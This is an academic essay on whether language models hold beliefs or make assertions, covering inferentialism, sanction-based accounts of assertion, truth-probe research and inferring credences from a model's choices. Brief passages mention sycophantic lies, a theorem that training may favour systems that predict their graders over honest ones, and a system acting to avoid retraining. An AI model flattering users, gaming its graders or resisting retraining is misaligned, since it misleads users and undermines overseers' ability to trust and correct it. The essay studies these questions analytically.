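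María Cerezo asks how accepting a sentence can give it meaning if we have to understand a sentence before we can accept it. Zalabardo answers that acceptance is a conscious feeling of conviction, which can occur before the sentence has been paired with any state of affairs. It would follow that a chatbot without feelings accepts nothing. We could ascribe beliefs to it, but it couldn't ascribe beliefs to us, even if it used the word "belief" exactly as we do. Zalabardo imagines two women who call the same actions right, one because she approves of them and the other because the Bible sanctions them. He thinks only the first means what we mean by "right", because meaning depends on how we decide to apply a word as well as on what we apply it to.

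### Brandom's scorekeepers

Price takes his account of what makes something a statement from Robert Brandom, who thinks that people change their standing with one another when they make assertions. Schlangen (2025) quotes Brandom's central idea, that to treat something as an assertion is to treat it as undertaking a commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such accounts normative because they define assertion by norms.

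Suppose Ann tells Ben that Canberra is the capital of Australia. She has undertaken a commitment, which is a social status, like owing money. Hanks also ties judgement to commitment, but he means a position the thinker takes in her own mind. Ann has also given Ben permission to rely on her claim, so if Carl asks Ben how he knows, Ben can refer him to Ann. She has accepted a duty to justify the claim if someone gives her good reason to, perhaps by showing them an atlas. If she can't, she loses her entitlement to the claim, and so does anyone who had only her word for it.

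Ben keeps score, meaning he tracks what Ann is committed to and what she is entitled to. Her claim also commits her to whatever follows from it, for example that Australia has a capital. If she has already said that the French embassy is in the capital, she is now committed to the embassy being in Canberra. She can't be entitled to both "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital", because each rules out the other. If she asserts both, Ben records both commitments and challenges her to give one up.

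Most of these inferences depend on what the words mean rather than on formal logic, and Brandom calls them material inferences. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital can reasonably infer that the parliament meets there, but further information can defeat such an inference. For example, Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, but the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague. On Brandom's account, a sentence gets its content from its place among inferences like these.

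He explains talk of what a claim is about in the same way. Suppose Ben's sister lives in Canberra, and Ann doesn't know this. Ben can report that Ann says, of the city where his sister lives, that it is the capital. To use her claim, he has to combine it with his own information, as he does here. For Brandom, words like "of" and "about" express this difference between what Ann would acknowledge and what Ben can conclude from her claim. He therefore explains reference as a product of how people use one another's claims, instead of starting from it.

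The account also reverses Russell's approach to the propositional bond problem. Russell began with Desdemona, loving and Cassio and had to join them. Brandom begins with whole claims and finds their parts by seeing which inferences hold when we replace words. If Ben's sister lives in Canberra, we can infer from "Canberra is inland" that her home town is inland, and we can infer the reverse. But we can only infer "Canberra is a city" from "Canberra is a capital", not the reverse. Roughly, names are the expressions for which such replacements work in both directions.

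Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that inferential roles don't combine as meanings should. If people infer that brown cows are dangerous, that inference becomes part of the role of "brown cow", although it doesn't come from the role of either "brown" or "cow". Inferentialists reply that languages are less compositional than Fodor and Lepore suppose. This may be right about "brown cow", but it leaves open Fodor's older question of why anyone who understands "Desdemona loves Cassio" also understands "Cassio loves Desdemona".

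Brandom prefers to speak of commitments instead of beliefs, because "belief" can cover both what a person would acknowledge and what follows from it. Zalabardo rejects the duty to justify one's claims. He thinks that a speaker who refuses to give reasons may deserve criticism but can still represent the world. Animals make the problem more serious, because a cat that runs to its bowl seems to believe that there is food in it, though it has never undertaken to justify anything. Brandom distinguishes creatures that use concepts in reasoning from those that merely sense things, and he would put the cat in the second group. People who are sure that cats have beliefs may accept his account of assertion but will probably reject it as an account of belief.

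### Reasoning without being answerable

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) presents language models as almost natural inferentialists. A model learns from its training text to go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit", which is a material inference, without being given the rule that all apples are fruit. Brandom explains words such as "it" by their links to earlier words, and attention makes such links. In a sentence about a happy pig, for example, the activations for "it" connect strongly with those for "pig". Inferentialism doesn't derive meaning from intentions, so it also avoids the argument that chatbot output is meaningless because models lack intentions.

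Arai and Tsugawa go further and argue that text-only models don't represent the world at all. If someone changed every "Apples are red" in the training text to "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would presumably describe apples as rainbow-coloured. But a child who learned only from falsified schoolbooks would also get things wrong, and we wouldn't conclude that her beliefs were never about apples. The example shows how much a model depends on the people who supply its text, but not that its states have no content about the world.

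Arai and Tsugawa also suggest that what is correct for a chatbot depends on a consensus with the people it talks to. They regard the negative feedback that human raters give in posttraining as a sanction in Brandom's sense. But Canberra would still be the capital of Australia if most raters preferred the answer "Sydney". Brandom insists on the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. Arai and Tsugawa try to keep this difference by distinguishing the view of someone inside a practice, who follows its norms, from that of an observer, who sees only dispositions. This helps if someone inside the practice can say that the raters were wrong, but the training signal contains only the raters' preferences.

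Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other difficulties. Brandom's theory deals in separate propositions, while a network computes with continuous vectors, and models don't identify names by testing substitutions. They also leave open whether a model really uses concepts in reasoning. The reversal failures are a further problem, because a model that can recall that A is married to B but not that B is married to A misses an inference that is part of the claim's content.

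In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton uses Price's distinction to reach a more limited conclusion. When a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", readers can infer that Paris is in France and rule out Lyon, and the model adjusts its answer if someone corrects it. Leighton concludes that the model has i-representational competence. It is harder to say whether its sentence is also about the world. A thermometer tracks the temperature even if nobody looks at it, but someone has to revise a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a new street. Leighton suggests that a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it as being about the world. This requires a practice in which they can challenge the sentence, have to withdraw it if it is wrong, and count observations against it. For example, if someone says that a train will arrive at 3 p.m. and it hasn't come by 3:15, people should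 stop relying on the claim.

On this proposal, when a chatbot produces "Canberra is the capital", the sentence could be about Australia because of what people do with it. That would not mean the chatbot believes it. Leighton assumes that models have no beliefs and calls them norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible, meaning that they adjust to norms but don't treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to.

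*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) puts the same contrast in Brandom's terms. People assess a model's outputs and take them into account in their own scorekeeping, but the model doesn't keep score. A critic could reply that chatbots do something very similar when they point out that a user has contradicted himself, or withdraw a claim and everything that depended on it. But a spreadsheet can record who owes money without holding anyone to the debt. A chatbot does far more, since it also argues and asks for reasons, but it may have nothing to lose. Schlangen says that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences.

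### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, turn this idea into two conditions that something must meet to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Models that have only been through pretraining fail the descriptive condition, since their function may be merely to produce probable text. Further training for correctness can give a model's outputs the function of being true. But Butlin and Viebahn think that even these models fail the sanction condition, which they derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms.

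Williams and Bayne explain that, for Butlin and Viebahn, sanctioning a speaker requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their assessments. The third condition is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn say that losing credibility would probably be bad for a system only if it were conscious or cared about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current systems are conscious or care about anything in this way.

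They justify this requirement with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it would be odd to say that it had been punished or had ever asserted anything.

Retraining a chatbot looks rather like recalibrating the thermometer, so Arai and Tsugawa can't call it a sanction without further argument. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) similarly finds that "improving" a model holds it responsible only in a trivial sense. The people who rate answers in training are also usually not the people the chatbot has misled. If it sends Ben to the wrong city, he can complain, but he may never speak to a version that his complaint has changed. Still, the comparison with the thermometer weakens if a system anticipates retraining and acts to avoid it, because such behaviour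 would be some evidence that the system cares how it is changed.

A penalty might also work on something that doesn't suffer. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a scheme of legal liability for AI agents, argues that these agents are goal-oriented, meaning that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. The proposal doesn't assume that they want or fear anything. If an agent needs a budget to finish its work, losing that budget when its reports turn out to be false makes it less likely to reach its goal. Whether this is bad *for the agent* depends on what caring about something involves. Some agents may already care if caring means pursuing a goal flexibly and protecting the means to it, but they may not if caring requires feelings.

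Williams and Bayne raise a different doubt by pointing out that losing credibility isn't really bad for a toddler, who can still learn from being told "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros". They conclude that a speaker can meet only part of the condition and still make proto-assertions, their intermediate category. They don't have to include the thermometer, because it can't defend or explain its readings. This treats borderline cases sensibly, but it doesn't show that chatbots make assertions in the full sense.

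Another suggestion is that the company, rather than its chatbot, may be the one making the assertion, because the company has something to lose. If a travel firm's chatbot says that the French embassy is in Sydney and a customer loses a day, a court might make the firm pay. Williams and Bayne discuss a model for this from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for the request she makes in the shop.

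Butlin and Viebahn answer that there are two ways to speak for someone else. A person who reads out a script makes no assertion of her own. A spokeswoman who decides what to say does make assertions, about what her employer thinks, but she needs the same abilities as any other speaker, and people can sanction her if she gets it wrong. So the firm's liability doesn't make the chatbot an asserter if it resembles the script reader, and if it resembles the spokeswoman, it has to meet the conditions for assertion itself.

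*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that commitments in speech hold between particular speakers, so passing them to the chatbot's owner leaves a responsibility gap. On Brandom's account, the customer is owed reasons as well as compensation. The firm can refund the ticket, but perhaps nobody there ever had a view about where the embassy is. The firm could close some of the gap by checking the chatbot's sources and undertaking to defend its answers, but then the firm would be the one committed to the claim, not the chatbot.

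### Is belief subject to norms that machines escape?

Even if chatbots can't make assertions, they might still have beliefs, as cats seem to. Some philosophers argue directly from the norms for belief, without relying on claims about assertion. A belief is correct only if it is true, and someone who has a belief ought to give it up when the evidence is strongly against it. She also ought not to hold beliefs that contradict each other. These norms don't apply to wishes. These philosophers argue that if a chatbot isn't subject to any norms, none of its states can be a belief.

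The argument depends on what "ought" means. A heart ought to pump blood, and a clock that shows three when it is four is wrong, though neither has a duty. If the norms of belief are standards of this kind, a system whose function is to describe things correctly may be subject to them. If they are duties that a believer must be able to recognise and follow, a chatbot may well not be subject to them, but neither are cats and babies. Someone who accepts that cats and babies have beliefs therefore can't use the argument against chatbots. Zalabardo would also resist it, because his procedure for ascribing beliefs doesn't rely on what anyone ought to believe.

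In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) argue that norms of coherence, for both beliefs and credences, apply only to some language models, depending on whether training has given the model the aim of truth. A model that only continues text has no reason to be consistent, since the people who wrote the text disagreed with each other, but a model further trained to give true answers does, because two contradictory answers can't both be true.

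To apply the norms to degrees of belief, they connect a model's credence in a claim with the probability that it assents when asked about it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Canberra is the capital, and 0.3 when asked whether it is false that Canberra is the capital. If these are its credences, they add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. This would be a mistake in a model with the aim of truth, but both numbers could be accurate forecasts in a model that merely predicts how a conversation will continue.

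Such mistakes don't show that the norms fail to apply, since people also break norms that apply to them. Experiments are needed to find out how coherent models' answers are. But if a model's answers were so incoherent that no set of credences came close to fitting them, the norms would have little to govern.

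## What do tests of a model's internal states show?

Researchers can read every number a neural network computes, so they can look for a model's beliefs in these activations as well as in its answers. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the activations are the more promising place. Economists and decision theorists often measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. They propose looking instead for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way of tagging sentences as true or false that the model then uses to work out what to write.

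### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer. They usually use the last token's activations, because attention has brought in information from the whole sentence. They then train the probe to predict from these activations alone whether the statement is true.

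Imagine that an activation consisted of only two numbers, and that the model produced (3, 1) for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and (1, 2) for "Sydney is the capital of Australia". On graph paper, these are two points. We can draw a line between them and count everything on Canberra's side as true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use linear probes that do this with the formula

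p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation for a statement, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts to fit the labels. The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the example, μ is (2, 1.5). If training gives w = (2, −1), the sum for Canberra is 2 × (3 − 2) − 1 × (1 − 1.5) = 2.5, which σ turns into 0.92. The sum for Sydney is −2.5, which becomes 0.08. On the dividing line the sum is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The weights define the truth direction, an arrow that crosses the line at a right angle from the false side to the true side.

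Real activations are much longer. One Llama model that Poulis and colleagues tested computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers. With that many numbers, a probe could usually separate 1,600 statements perfectly even if they were labelled at random. Researchers therefore score a probe on statements that were not in its training set. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements get 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly and scores 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false statement higher scores 0.

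### Four criteria for a belief-like state

A high score shows that the activations carry information about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein require more before calling a representation belief-like, and propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to be right, because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. If a model wrote excellent travel guides while its supposed beliefs about geography were mostly false, something other than those beliefs would have to explain the guides. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on lies might reasonably believe falsehoods, but they think this would be much harder to test. Like Davidson's interpreter, they start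 from true beliefs, and they hope to find the false ones later, once the method has been shown to work.

Coherence requires a probe's readings of related sentences to fit together. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" gets 0.9 and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" gets 0.8, the sentence that joins them with "and" shouldn't get 0.85, because two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone. The reading should also stay the same when someone rephrases "the cup is to the right of the dog" as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If it changed, we wouldn't know which reading gave the model's view. A probe can be accurate but incoherent if it sorts simple statements correctly but fails when someone adds "not". It can also be coherent but inaccurate, as a consistent novel is when it puts the Australian parliament in Sydney. The claims that are true in the story fit together,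 but some of them are false of Australia.

Uniformity requires one way of reading the activations to work on every subject. Truth about cities and truth about numbers might lie along different directions, or along the same direction with the ends swapped. A probe trained on cities would then fail on numbers, even if it were accurate and coherent about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is mainly practical. They want to find out what a model believes about questions that people can't yet answer, and there are no labels for training a new probe on those questions. If a model tracked truth differently for different subjects, they would accept that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single representation of them.

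Use requires the model to draw on the state as a person draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity made the model recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been using the state. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters could read the expertise of a model's audience from its activations, but pushing the activations along the corresponding direction didn't steer its output, so the model doesn't seem to use that information. Conversely, a direction that made a model say "yes" more often would change its answers without having anything to do with truth.

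### Early probes and a test of all four criteria

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small neural network, on a language model's activations for simple statements about cities, animals and other topics, and it distinguished true statements from false ones well. Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels. It looks for a way of reading the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Azaria and Mitchell's statements had included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. They found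 the method of Burns and colleagues fragile too.

Marks and Tegmark then found linear truth directions that carried over from one set of statements to another. They could make a model treat false statements as true by altering its activations along these directions. But the directions for affirmative and negated sentences about cities differed. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained this difference with two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statement is negated.

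Corona Mendozza and Søgaard have since tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer adds to) and on the outputs of single attention heads (the units within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens). Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, since steering their activations along a probe's direction worked reliably. When the training data covered varied subjects, the probes found truth directions that were consistent across those subjects, which counts in favour of uniformity.

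Coherence was only moderate. Corona Mendozza and Søgaard measured it by calibrating the probes, so that a reading of 0.8 can be treated as a probability of 0.8, and by testing them on datasets the probes had not been trained on. The results were especially encouraging for attention heads. They conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires a state to play only a simple version of a belief's causal role.

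This is good evidence that large models contain something belief-like, and stronger evidence than a high accuracy score would be. The moderate coherence is harder to interpret. When a probe gives different readings for sentences with the same meaning, the model's internal states may be inconsistent, or the probe may be responding to the wording.

### Does one direction work everywhere?

Training a probe on varied subjects can also make a representation look more uniform than it is. A model might mark truth about cities with the first of two numbers and truth about sums with the second. True and false statements about cities would then have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false sums would have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on both subjects can learn the direction (1, 1), which sorts all four correctly although the model has no common marker for truth. Testing a probe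 on a subject missing from its training is more informative.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They used statements from five areas: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one area worked well on the others. It failed, with a score of only about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to a science question because a user with an impressive CV preferred another. A probe trained on all the data together worked in every case, including these lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has truth directions that vary in generality, from some that work for a single subject to some that work for all.

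They also tested for use by adding the directions to a smaller Llama model's activations while it answered factual questions. On average, directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the general direction is just a combination of specific ones, like (1, 1) in the example, and only the specific ones influence the output. The test may also have favoured the specific directions, since most of them came from factual subjects. But if this explanation is right, the general direction meets the criterion of uniformity and the specific ones meet the criterion of use, while a single belief-like representation would have to meet both. Corona Mendozza and Søgaard's positive results would likewise be most persuasive if the same directions passed every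 test.

The results also depend on which layer is probed. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onwards these were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, ranking nearly every false sentence above the true ones. They may have been detecting whether a city and a country go together, which is roughly all that Pinker thinks a language model records. Probes from the middle layers did well on sentences with "not". Bürger and colleagues found their two directions in a layer partway through this change.

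*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked when "and" or "or" joined two of them, though less well with "or" on several topics. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appeared only in later layers for arithmetic and for claims that need working out, such as that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. This doesn't count against belief, since people also have to work out such claims. They also found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction, and can make probes work better on other factual statements. Perhaps a model can read a sentence without judging whether it is true, as a proofreader can when checking spelling.

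Text before a statement can also affect a probe, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) showed by adding supporting and contradicting sentences. Some of this sensitivity is welcome, because beliefs should respond to evidence. It is more of a problem if the text changes the direction itself, since a probe trained without that text may then be inaccurate. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured this in four models in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They had each model support or refute a statement, with and without background text, and compared the vectors that lead from its false answers to its true ones. The vectors with and without the text were almost at right angles in the early layers. They came closer together in the middle layers but never coincided. The angle was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training, so probes may be least reliable in those cases.

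When a model reads a sentence about what someone believes, it can be unclear whose view a probe of its internal states captures. If someone tells a capable model that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, the model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that two mechanisms produce these answers. A "slot" holds a colour, and a "router" selects either Anna's view or the facts, depending on the question. According to Steele's summary of the paper, transferring the slot's contents from one case to the other moved the answer 87 to 95% of the way in three models, which suggests that the slot doesn't record whose colour it holds. A probe that read only the slot would find "blue" without showing whether the cup is blue or Anna merely thinks so. The result fits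 the usual view that the same content can go with different attitudes, though here the model ascribes the attitude to Anna.

### Held true, widely believed or likely to be said

The most serious objection to truth probes is Friedman and Duede's point about ambiguous labels, that a probe may be detecting some other property that usually accompanies truth. The problem is hard to avoid because researchers can label only settled questions. They can't include "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or "humans have free will", because nobody could say whether the probe had got them right. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nearly all settled truths are also things that most Westerners believe, that scientists accept and that anyone can check online. The method of Burns and colleagues could pick out what most Westerners believe even without labels, because those beliefs are also fairly coherent.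 Another obvious property that a probe might detect, in a system trained to predict text, is how likely people are to say the sentence.

One remedy is to test on claims that have some of these properties but not others. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model sees examples of claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then has to classify common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that classifies claims by how true they sound will do badly. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between classifying claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, and more training did not steadily improve them. This test used the models' answers, but researchers could also train a probe on the obvious claims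 and test it on the misconceptions and surprising truths.

Researchers who test a belief probe on common misconceptions would have to interpret the results carefully, because the model may itself believe a misconception, in which case the probe should classify it as true. That classification would count against the probe only if the model otherwise treated the claim as false, for example by correcting users who repeat it. A probe should also not have to classify every claim as "true" or "false", since a model may have no information about some claims, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise several assumptions behind existing probes and use a classifier with more than two categories.

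Rewording statements in unfamiliar ways also tests whether a probe depends on how likely a sentence is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the new wording. In all four model families they tested, the probes separated true from false statements less well as the wording became less probable. They had trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline was not due only to using old probes on unfamiliar text. The separation also got worse for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

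This is good evidence that the models' truth representations depend on familiar phrasing, which is a failure of coherence. It is weaker evidence that probes detect how likely people are to say something, because a typo makes the true and false versions of a statement less likely by about the same amount. People can also fail to recognise a fact in a garbled sentence. Failing to recognise a fact in good French would be harder to excuse, if the model otherwise handled French well.

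Role-play separates what a character would say from what the model otherwise treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested them on false claims each figure would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. They scaled readings of the models' internal states so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After training on 300 in-character answers, a Llama model played its parts fluently, but its readings for these claims rose by only 0.05. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model maintained the claims 14% of the time.

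These probes were therefore not simply detecting what the character would say. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the false claims a character would endorse from those the character would reject, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. But the truth probes could still have been detecting what modern texts usually say, since modern texts reject the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

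Ying and colleagues tried to separate truth from what a user expects. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because those statements went against the instruction. On this scoring, a probe that detected only truth would get close to 0, and one that detected only what the user expected would get close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements got about 0.55, so they seem to have detected neither cleanly. The probe trained on all the data did well here too, so it can't have been detecting literal truth alone.

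Their results on fiction are also ambiguous. Probes trained on facts worked on sentences such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", although no reader of Tolkien thinks this happened. The probes may detect what is correct to say. They may instead detect belief about the story, since the sentence is a natural way of making a claim about the story, and readers believe that claim. Researchers could test the probes on "Frodo was a real person" to see which explanation is better.

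Interventions could separate some of these properties more directly. For example, researchers could push a model's reading for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" towards truth. If the underlying state records what most people think, the change should affect the model's answer to a question about public opinion. If it records what the model holds true, the change should affect where the model sends a traveller who needs an embassy, and its answer about public opinion could stay the same. Even this test wouldn't distinguish belief from acceptance, because acceptance can also guide action.

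### Can training make a machine report its beliefs?

If an AI system reliably told us what it believed, we would have less need of probes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a limit on how far training can guarantee this. The proof represents a system's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings, with variables such as sunshine and temperature, arrows showing which variables affect which, and probabilities for their values. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the system's model, given the system's observations, and truthful if it gives the actual value. The proof assumes that the system's model has the same variables as the real environment, that questions refer to them unambiguously, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. The proof therefore takes for granted that the system has beliefs with definite contents.

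An engineer might train a system to say whether computer programs are correct by grading its answers. Suppose she makes no mistakes during training, but would miss some very subtle bugs. A system that reports its own best guess can earn full marks, and so can one that predicts what she would say. Their answers will differ only on bugs that she would miss. According to the theorem, training that favours neither kind of system when both perform equally well may produce the one that predicts the engineer. If she makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, the best way to earn marks is to predict her verdicts, and every fully capable system will do so.

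This means that no training that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. It doesn't show that such training will usually fail, and it doesn't rule out methods that use a system's internal states, which the paper suggests for further work. The theorem isn't about probes, but a truth probe trained on human labels has a similar weakness, because labels that are all correct fit "true" and "what the labellers think is true" equally well.

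### If belief is not an inner state

For a representationalist, an accurate, coherent and uniform state that a model uses would be strong evidence of belief, if one of the theories of content explains what the state is about. For a dispositionalist, such a state at most produces the dispositions that make up a belief. It can still be useful evidence, because if one state produces a model's answers about Canberra in a hundred situations, we have some reason to expect the same answer in untested situations. Steering changes what a model is disposed to say and do, so a dispositionalist can agree that it changes the model's beliefs, as a drug might change a person's.

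A dispositionalist has no reason to insist on uniformity, however. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this criterion goes against the spirit of accounts that don't require inner representations. A model could use one mechanism for cities and another for sums, and still talk and act consistently on both subjects. Even if every probe failed on such a model, a dispositionalist could still say that it had many beliefs.

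An interpretationist can use a probe to choose between explanations. A travel program that sends a customer to the wrong city for the French embassy may have made a mistake, or it may have wanted the customer to miss the embassy. The second explanation becomes more plausible if the probe gives a high reading for "the French embassy is in Canberra" and programs with such readings usually give other customers the right address. But on this account the reading matters only because it helps to predict behaviour. Brandom would find a probe even less useful, because it sorts sentences into two groups without showing what the model would infer from them or whether anyone could hold the model to them.

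Representationalists and dispositionalists can disagree about the same machine even when they accept the same measurements. Sturgeon and colleagues also put their Llama model through a deeper kind of character training, which teaches a worldview as well as a way of speaking. The model then defended its character's false beliefs against challenge 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, while the probe's readings for those beliefs rose by only about 0.12. A representationalist who trusted the probe would conclude that the model's beliefs had changed only a little and that most of the rest was performance. A dispositionalist would give more weight to how the model defended the beliefs and reasoned from them, and might call it an in-between case, partway to believing in the aether.

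## What do tests of a model's answers and choices show?

A dispositionalist who judges a model by what it says and does has to decide how consistent its answers must be. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has kidney disease and then advises against testing for it. The model may have no settled opinion, or it may have one and judge that the test isn't worthwhile. Smolin and Wilder's method for such cases infers a single number from some of a model's answers about a case, treats it as the model's credence, and measures how well it predicts the other answers.

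### One number behind sixteen answers

One test patient is a 70-year-old man who reports neither high blood pressure nor diabetes. The model receives his details with 16 different requests. In three of them, it estimates how likely he is to have chronic kidney disease by stating a probability, picking one of five ranges, or picking a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other 13 call for a decision, such as whether to screen him.

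Smolin and Wilder assume that one credence, z, lies behind all 16 answers. For the decisions, their formula is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β > 0

Here a = 1 means that the model says yes, for example by recommending screening. The logit turns a probability into a number that can take any real value, with 0 for even odds. Each request has its own α, which measures how readily the model says yes, and its own β, which measures how strongly the answer depends on the credence. If α = 2.77 and β = 4, the model recommends screening 94% of the time at a credence of 0.5, half the time at one third, and 6% of the time at 0.2. Increasing α and β in the same proportion would bring the model closer to a strict cut-off at one third.

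β has to be positive because otherwise z could predict a model's choices without behaving like a credence. With a negative β, the model would be less likely to screen a patient the more probable it thought his disease.

The formula also has to be simple. If any function were allowed, z could just encode the answers. You could write sixteen yes-or-no answers as the digits of one number, such as 0.1011001110001011, and use a function that reads off the fifth digit to get the fifth answer. This would reproduce every answer, even if the model had tossed a coin each time. Smolin and Wilder guard against this by restricting the formula and by predicting answers they had not used to infer z. They also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, and neither noticeably improved the predictions.

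### The same choice in three forms

Twelve of the thirteen decisions come in matched sets of three. One prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 1/(r + 1). Another offers a bet that wins r points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. The third says that missing a case is r times as bad as screening a healthy person. For someone with credence z, the expected gain from the bet is

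z × r − (1 − z) × 1

which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). Screening has an expected cost of 1 − z, and not screening has an expected cost of z × r, so screening becomes the better choice at the same point. With r = 2, the threshold is 33.3%, and a model with a credence of 0.4 should say yes to all three prompts. Smolin and Wilder also used r = 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

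The choice made by the program that booked a flight to Canberra fitted several combinations of credence and dislike of mistakes. Here the prompt states how bad mistakes are, which helps to separate the two. The observer still has to assume that the model treats mistakes as being that bad, but can check whether its cut-off moves when r changes.

### How good the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder used two domains besides the kidney patients, whose details come from a US health survey. In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves, and the model judges whether a particular player is one. In the third domain, the model reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions will produce the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each domain and nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They set aside a fifth of the cases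 for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

The predictions were scored by concordance and R². Concordance, like AUROC, measures how often the predictions rank two cases correctly, and R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. The highly capable models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60 to 90%. Weaker models scored much lower. Their probability of saying yes rose only slightly and erratically with z, whereas the highly capable models switched from no to yes at a nearly sharp cut-off.

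In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the prompts with a stated threshold, bet or cost, and measured z against the threshold that each prompt implied. They then predicted answers for a form of prompt or a domain that they had not used to fit the formula. For the most capable models, the ranking remained almost perfect and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is the most impressive result, because a formula that carries over from werewolves to survey experiments suggests that z plays the same role in each domain. A formula that worked only for kidney patients might have captured some peculiarity of medical advice.

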